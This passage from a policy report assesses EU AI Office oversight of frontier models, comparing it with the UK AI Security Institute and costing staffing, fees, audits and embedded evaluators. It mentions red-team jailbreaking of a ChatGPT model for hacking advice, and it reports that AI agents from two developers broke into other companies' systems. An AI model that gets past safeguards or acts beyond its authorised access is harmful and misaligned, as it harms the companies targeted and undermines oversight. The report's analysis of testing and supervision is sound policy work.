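The institute cannot fine a company or compel it to share a model or documents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its work depends on developers' goodwill. They call the institute highly effective but say that its early access to new models has been under threat.

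The institute also sees less of a company's internal work than a supervisor should. It says it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how companies train the top models. Companies may well explain their general approach and withhold the details. The AI Office can demand documents on training from any provider.

Cooperation works well when a developer wants to fix a problem. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

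If a company refuses to fix a weakness, the institute can publish its findings or tell ministers. It may lose access to the next model if it publishes, which gives it some reason to be lenient, but the evidence that it is lenient is weak. The institute keeps much of its research private, but that is sensible for research on weapons, and its report on Claude Mythos Preview did not play down the risks.

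Ministers listen to the institute. In July 2026 a government spokeswoman said the institute would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In a November letter, its directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham cited the letter when he called for an international agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Most regulators get less attention than this, but a prime minister without a law to use can, like the institute, only ask companies to cooperate.

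After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks and stop unsafe training or releases, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would supply the technical evidence. Separating the two could help the institute keep developers' trust, although companies may share less once its findings can lead to a ban.

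### The institute and the AI Office on the five-part test

| Part of the test | The institute's position | Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Regular data | Only what companies volunteer | Mostly not met | Partly met |
| (b) Named staff all year | Specialists for each kind of risk, but no public sign of a team for each company | Unclear | Unclear |
| (c) Examinations it starts itself | Can test released models, but needs the developer's consent for unreleased ones | Partly met | Met on paper |
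| (d) Its own testing | Repeated tests of models from several companies, before and after release | Met | Mostly not met |
| (e) Checks on remedies | Companies report their fixes and the institute can test again, but cannot order a fix | Partly met | Too early to score |

Neither the institute nor the AI Office supervises developers continuously. The institute is clearly ahead on testing, which takes the most skilled staff, while the AI Office is ahead on regular data collection and examinations, where legal powers help most.

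### How far the AI Office could rely on British findings

The institute studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, which closely match the Commission's four main kinds of systemic risk. It also publishes many of its testing tools, so the AI Office could use them without asking permission.

The institute's published findings are the easiest for the AI Office to use. The office could read the results for Claude Mythos Preview in April, almost five months before the EU confirmed that one of its own agencies had access to the model. Such results can help it decide which company to question and what to ask. But they give success rates rather than full records of the tests, so the office could not check them properly or defend them if the provider objected. The institute may also have tested a different version of the model from the one on sale in the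 EU.

The unpublished findings would be more useful, but the institute shares them only with certain government agencies and companies. Developers give it access voluntarily, and some might stop if it passed the results to an authority that can fine them. That risk is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing than any formal secrecy rule.

The AI Office might also be unable to send the institute a provider's documents and ask what to test. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if an agreement ensures adequate confidentiality. The institute is not a regulator, so it may not qualify. The EU and the UK have had an agreement on classified information since 2021, but a developer's trade secrets are not automatically classified.

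The AI Office would do better to ask the developer for the unpublished findings. The institute shares its results with the developer whose model it tested, and Article 91 lets the AI Office demand information from that developer. In its requests of August 2026, the AI Office already asked companies what they had done about outside evaluators' recommendations. A developer could object that it had promised the British government secrecy, particularly where the findings concern weapons, but it would have more difficulty withholding its own account of what it fixed.

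The AI Office could not order a provider to reduce a systemic risk based on even a complete British report alone, because such an order requires an evaluation under Article 92. The report could justify starting an evaluation and help the evaluators decide what to examine. It is unclear whether the Commission could appoint a foreign government's institute to carry out the evaluation. The Commission would at least have to examine the institute's independence. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic shares after joining, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to another British government project, a biosecurity laboratory.

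On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Commission should accept the offer, at least for help designing tests and training its evaluators, which need not involve any company's secrets. Depending on the institute for test results would be riskier, because if the White House again restricted foreign access to an American model, the institute could lose access along with the AI Office.

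## Proposals to enlarge the AI Office and ways to pay for it

The think tank Pour Demain has the most specific plan for a larger AI Office. According to Christoph, the think tank judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate in a 2026 report and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. That is more people than the whole office had in July 2026, and three to four times the estimated 40 to 55 who supervise models now.

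Other proposals give similar numbers but count different groups. Transformer reported that Axel Voss wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, nearly triple the 72 they had in July. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a proposal for 100 full-time equivalents in the AI Safety unit and 200 across all staff who implement the AI Act. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Several of these figures come from people who already wanted stricter enforcement and may well have known each other's numbers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the AI Office needs this many staff.

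Experts outside this debate also consider resources important. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel over several rounds, a method called a Delphi survey, and reports an average importance of 4.44 out of 5 for sufficient resources at the AI Office and national authorities. The panel was small (the published totals imply only 18 answers to that question), and its members could rate resources as important without saying what should be cut to pay for them.

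### What 160 people could do

Pour Demain's minimum of 160 people would give the AI Office 16 per provider if there are 10 providers, 10.7 if there are 15, and 8 if there are 20. This is close to the ECB's own 12 to 15 supervisors per large bank, but below the 24 to 33 when national staff are counted.

The workloads estimated earlier make it possible to check whether 160 is a reasonable number. The breakdown below is an illustration and not Pour Demain's own calculation:

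| Task | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| A standing team of five for each of 10 leading providers | 50 |
| Repeating the main tests on every major release from those providers | 65 |
| Developing new tests and running the testing environment | 15 |
| Legal work on requests, measures and fines | 15 |
| Copyright, training data and providers of less capable models | 10 |
| Management and administration | 5 |
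| **Total** | **160** |

Testing, the largest item, is based on the earlier estimate of 14,400 working days a year. A different number of releases or days per test would change the total considerably, so 130 or 200 people would be just as defensible. But the breakdown shows that 160 is not excessive, and that most of the new staff would need to be able to test models or follow a developer closely.

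The Commission would also have to decide which risks the new staff work on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not put all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. An office that hires mainly security specialists cannot easily move them to biological risk or manipulation later.

Expanding to 160 people by 2030 would be difficult. Starting from 40 to 55 at the end of 2026, the office would need a net gain of about 26 to 30 people a year for four years. If 15% of the staff left each year, it would have to hire more than 40 a year. Transformer reported that the Commission hired 27 technology specialists for the whole office in its two recruitment rounds of 2024. Money alone would not fix this while the Commission keeps its citizenship rule and slow hiring procedures.

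Earlier promises of staff are another reason for caution, because governments and EU institutions often announce a headcount without saying who will do what. In December 2023 the AI Act's supporters heard that 80 additional people would implement it. A year later, Voss complained in the European Business Review that the new staff seemed to be spread across the AI Office, with some working on international coordination and AI for societal good. A promise of 160 staff would do little for the supervision of models unless the Commission reserved the posts for that work.

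### The pressure from Parliament

Staffing became a political issue in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos. At a committee debate on 6 May, the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose questioned whether the EU had the money to deal with such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

The 30 members who wrote to Henna Virkkunen that month mainly asked for other measures: access for ENISA, a European plan against AI-assisted hacking, and new rules on reporting and fixing security flaws, according to tportal's *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje*. The Commission cited its many technical meetings with Anthropic and its upcoming powers, but did not say who would carry out the tests once it had access.

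The Commission has offered the 38 posts planned since November 2025 and the part-time experts of its Scientific Panel. Each falls far short of the staffing Pour Demain recommends.

Member states have been ambivalent about a stronger office. In February 2026 they were working on a compromise that would have widened the AI Office's role but limited its enforcement powers, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers*. They must also approve the EU budget, so any plan that relies on it needs their support.

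### Paying from the EU budget

At the Commission's staffing rates, 160 people would cost €16 million a year if all were contract agents and €30 million if all were officials. An assumed €10 million for outside testing would bring the total to between €26 million and €40 million a year.

The EU could easily afford this. In July 2025, the Commission proposed the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034 in *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future*. The proposal includes €1.8 trillion for programmes, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber, digital programmes*. Seven years of supervision at the rates above would cost about €180 million to €280 million, less than 0.02% of that amount.

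On 28 April 2026, the European Parliament adopted a position that would give AgoraEU, a proposed programme for culture, media and civil society, €2.14 billion more than the Commission offered, according to Culture Action Europe's *European Parliament proposes a budgetary increase for AgoraEU* (2026). About a tenth of that increase would pay for the enlarged supervision of AI models for all seven years.

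Supervisors compete for funding with causes that have better-organised supporters. In November 2026, 59 European founders and scientists asked EU leaders for a large AI budget, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They warned that anything not secured in the current negotiations will not exist before 2035. Their five demands cover simpler rules, capital for growing companies, investment, research institutes and a competitiveness strategy, but not supervision.

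They want the investment to come partly from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, which would absorb Digital Europe. Supervision and support for AI companies could therefore keep competing for the same money. Virkkunen told journalists in October that the most important task was to speed up the creation of European models, TVN24 reported. The AI Office itself runs an initiative to promote frontier AI in Europe and consults developers and investors on it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. A separate budget line for supervision would at least make any transfer between supervision and company support visible.

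One clear advantage of the general budget over a fee is that the supervisor's income does not depend on the companies it supervises, so no company can threaten that income by leaving the EU market or challenging a bill in court.

### How the fee on large platforms works

The closest EU precedent for a fee on AI providers is in the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 of that act makes their providers pay a yearly supervisory fee. The Commission calculates it in three steps:

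1. It estimates in advance what its supervision of these services will cost.
2. It divides the cost among the services according to their average number of monthly active users in the EU.
3. It caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

In the first round, in 2023, the Commission set out to collect about €45 million in fees, a little more than the most expensive version of the enlarged AI supervision would cost. The fees pay for the staff who enforce the Digital Services Act and their studies, computer systems and other expenses. In early 2025 the Commission said it wanted about 200 people on that work by the end of the year, so a fee can support a larger team than the one Pour Demain proposes.

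The cap depends on profit, so a provider that makes a loss pays nothing, no matter how many users it has or how much supervisory work it causes. Other providers make up the difference, up to their own caps. Meta has objected that profitable companies end up paying for the supervision of unprofitable ones.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the first fees for Meta and TikTok, in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* and *TikTok Technology v Commission*. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those same decisions. The Court held that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a more general kind of rule to which Parliament and the member states can object before it takes effect.

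The Court objected to the procedure, not to charging companies for their supervision. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to correct the mistake. An AI fee could avoid the same problem if the law itself or a delegated act specified exactly how to calculate each provider's share.

### What a fee on AI providers might look like

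The AI Act contains no such fee, so the EU would have to amend it. The Commission could not add AI models to the platform fee either, because Article 43 of the Digital Services Act covers only services the Commission has designated under that act. ChatGPT is now a designated service, so OpenAI could owe the platform fee for it in any year the company makes a profit, while paying nothing for supervision of the model behind the chatbot.

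The formula for platforms would not suit AI models well. Many people use a model through another company's product, so nobody has a reliable count of its users. The profit cap would be a bigger problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for most of their existence and would pay nothing in a loss-making year. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would then pay for the supervision of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused much of the AI Office's work in 2026.

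The ECB's method, with a minimum payment and a variable part, is a better starting point. Suppose supervision costs €40 million a year, 15 providers share a tenth of that equally, and each provider's worldwide revenue from AI determines its share of the rest:

- Each provider pays a minimum of about €267,000.
- A provider with 30% of the group's AI revenue pays €10.8 million on top, or about €11 million in total.
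- A small provider with 0.5% of the revenue pays €180,000 on top, or about €450,000 in total.

Such a fee would not burden small firms much. If the small provider has yearly costs of €500 million, the fee is less than 0.1% of that. The legislator could halve the minimum fee for such companies, as the ECB does for its smallest banks. Start-ups whose models stay below the computation threshold would pay nothing, as would the thousands of firms that only build products on other companies' models.

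Revenue is an imperfect measure of supervisory work, because a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. Charging extra for each major release would reflect the workload better, but it would also encourage providers to describe a new model as an update. It seems safer to base fees on revenue and ignore the number of releases.

A fee would be more predictable than the yearly EU budget and would grow with the industry. It would not guarantee staff, as the ECB's capped headcount shows. Payments would be less likely to give providers influence over the AI Office if the fee were compulsory and the Commission set it by a fixed formula, because a provider could not withhold money when it disliked a decision.

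The greatest obstacle to charging providers a fee is probably opposition from the United States. Most of the providers that would pay are American, and the US government has already reacted strongly to EU action against its technology companies, most recently over a fine for Google in July 2026. Michael McNamara told Dagens PS that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A fee would make that more likely, even though it would be tiny compared with a fine. The EU would also need time to pass the fee. If the Commission proposed it in 2027, the first payments might not arrive before 2029 or 2030, so the general budget would have to pay for most of the AI Office's growth until then.

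### Buying tests instead of hiring testers

Contractors are the most direct substitute for permanent evaluators. Testing four releases a year from each of 10 providers for all four kinds of risk would take 160 sets of tests. If each set takes 90 working days and a contractor charges €1,200 a day, a set costs €108,000 and the whole programme about €17 million. Having 65 of its own staff do the same work would cost the Commission between €6.6 million and €12.3 million.

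Contracting is therefore more expensive, but the Commission would have to recruit far fewer people. If its staff spent 15 days commissioning and checking each set of tests, the work would take about 11 people instead of 65, and the total would fall from 160 to about 106. The Commission could also start sooner. The main limit is the small supply of qualified evaluators. If the office and the developers both tried to hire the same few laboratories, prices would rise and the laboratories would have more conflicts of interest.

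Automated testing would reduce the work further. If it halved the days each set of tests takes, 33 people could do the work of 65. It would help least with the most important tests, such as trying to get around a new safeguard, because a person has to devise an attack that nobody has tried.

### Making companies pay for audits

Mandatory independent audits would move much of the work and cost to the providers. One model is Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than 10 years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

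The AI Act has no equivalent for models. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to using independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, but allows exceptions, for example when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator. A legal duty would cover companies that have not signed, such as Meta, and give the AI Office a comparable report on every provider each year.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to soften criticism, even with the rules on independence. The AI Office could reduce this problem by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging the provider. This would resemble contracted evaluation, except that companies would pay instead of taxpayers.

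Audits also work best where everyone agrees on good practice. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed standards, but evaluators still disagree about how to find out what a model can do. An annual report would also miss most model releases. An audit might replace a good deal of the AI Office's work on stable subjects, such as whether a company protects its model weights against theft, but it would replace very little of the work on a new model's capabilities.

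### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Someone who works inside a developer could see test results as they come in, notice when a team skips a planned check and question the engineers directly. They could raise problems before a release, when a model is easier to change.

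This sounds much like the resident examiners of American bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, stations staff at the largest national banks. But the similarity is mostly one of location:

| | Resident bank examiner | Evaluator embedded under a company's pledge | Expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The supervisor | The company, or an organisation it agrees to admit | The Commission |
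| Who pays them | The supervisor, from fees that banks must pay | The company or the evaluator's own funders | The Commission |
| Who receives the reports | The supervisor | Whoever the agreement names | The Commission |
| Who can end the access | The supervisor | The company | The Commission, within the time limit of its decision |

A resident examiner who finds a problem at a bank can report it to an authority that can order the bank to fix it. An evaluator embedded in an AI company can publish what they find only if the agreement allows it, and the company can withdraw the invitation. A pledge also lasts only as long as the company's managers want to keep it.

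There is no public sign that either company has agreed to let embedded evaluators report to the AI Office. The AI Office could demand the evaluators' findings from the company, but it would need its own evaluation before ordering mitigation. Appointing the embedded evaluators to carry out that evaluation would be awkward under the Commission's independence rules.

The AI Office could come closer to resident examination on its own by placing one of its experts with a provider for the length of an evaluation, with the same access to the model as the provider's employees. The placement would be temporary, and the provider might challenge repeated extensions. But even three months around a major release would let the expert see far more than a model report contains.

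Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time, whether for a public or private supervisor, may also start to share the engineers' view of which risks matter, and they may hope for a job there. Bank supervisors deal with this risk by rotating staff, which takes more people than the AI Office has. Embedded evaluators can give the Office much better information, but someone who does not depend on the company still has to judge that information.

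### The case against expansion

Cost is the weakest objection to enlarging the AI Office, since even €40 million a year is small for the EU and for the industry. A more serious objection is that Europe has few experts in testing frontier models, and hiring another 100 for Brussels would take some of them away from universities, independent laboratories and European developers. National authorities also need AI specialists, and the European Commission says effective enforcement depends on member states giving those authorities adequate resources.

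Industry worries more about competitiveness. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, Marianne Tordeux Bitker of the start-up association France Digitale feared that the AI Act would create barriers that benefit American and Chinese competitors, according to Brussels Signal's *New bureaucratic office will boost EU AI sector, EC claims* (2024). In their letter of November 2026, the founders ask for binding cuts to red tape. These complaints are mainly about the rules, which stay the same whether 40 or 160 people enforce them. More staff could even help European companies by answering their questions faster and checking that their larger American rivals comply. The objection would be stronger if the new staff created reporting duties to keep themselves busy, a real danger in any growing authority.

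Some critics also fear duplication. National market surveillance authorities already check AI products after they reach the market, and separate supervisors may be responsible for banks or law enforcement, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. The Commission also supervises ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. Oversight of products is therefore likely to overlap, but no other authority in the EU supervises the models themselves. Sharing test methods with the British institute, the nearest equivalent, or through the international network of testing bodies to which the EU belongs would save some work, but the AI Office would still make its own decisions.

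The most persuasive objection to enlarging the AI Office is that it does not need to follow every provider equally closely. Under its guidelines, the Commission places more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and sends more requests to those that did not. Christoph argues that the first cases under the Digital Services Act made other platforms take the law more seriously, even without early fines. If a few well-chosen cases have that effect on AI providers, a smaller team could achieve a lot.

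That argument is partly right, but to target enforcement the office still has to know which companies to investigate. The two developers whose agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026 had both signed the code, so signing is a poor guide to which company needs attention. The few cases the office chose would also have to be strong, which in this field requires testing the model.

A targeted approach, in which the AI Office closely follows only the five leading developers, would require considerably fewer staff. A team of five for each developer would take 25 people, and testing all their major releases would take another 33. With 10 people for the remaining providers and 20 for legal work, new tests and management, the total is 88. If contractors did most of the testing, about 60 would be enough. The AI Office could reach that number within two years if it assigned about half of the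 40 recruits it expects in 2027 to work on models and kept the people it already has.
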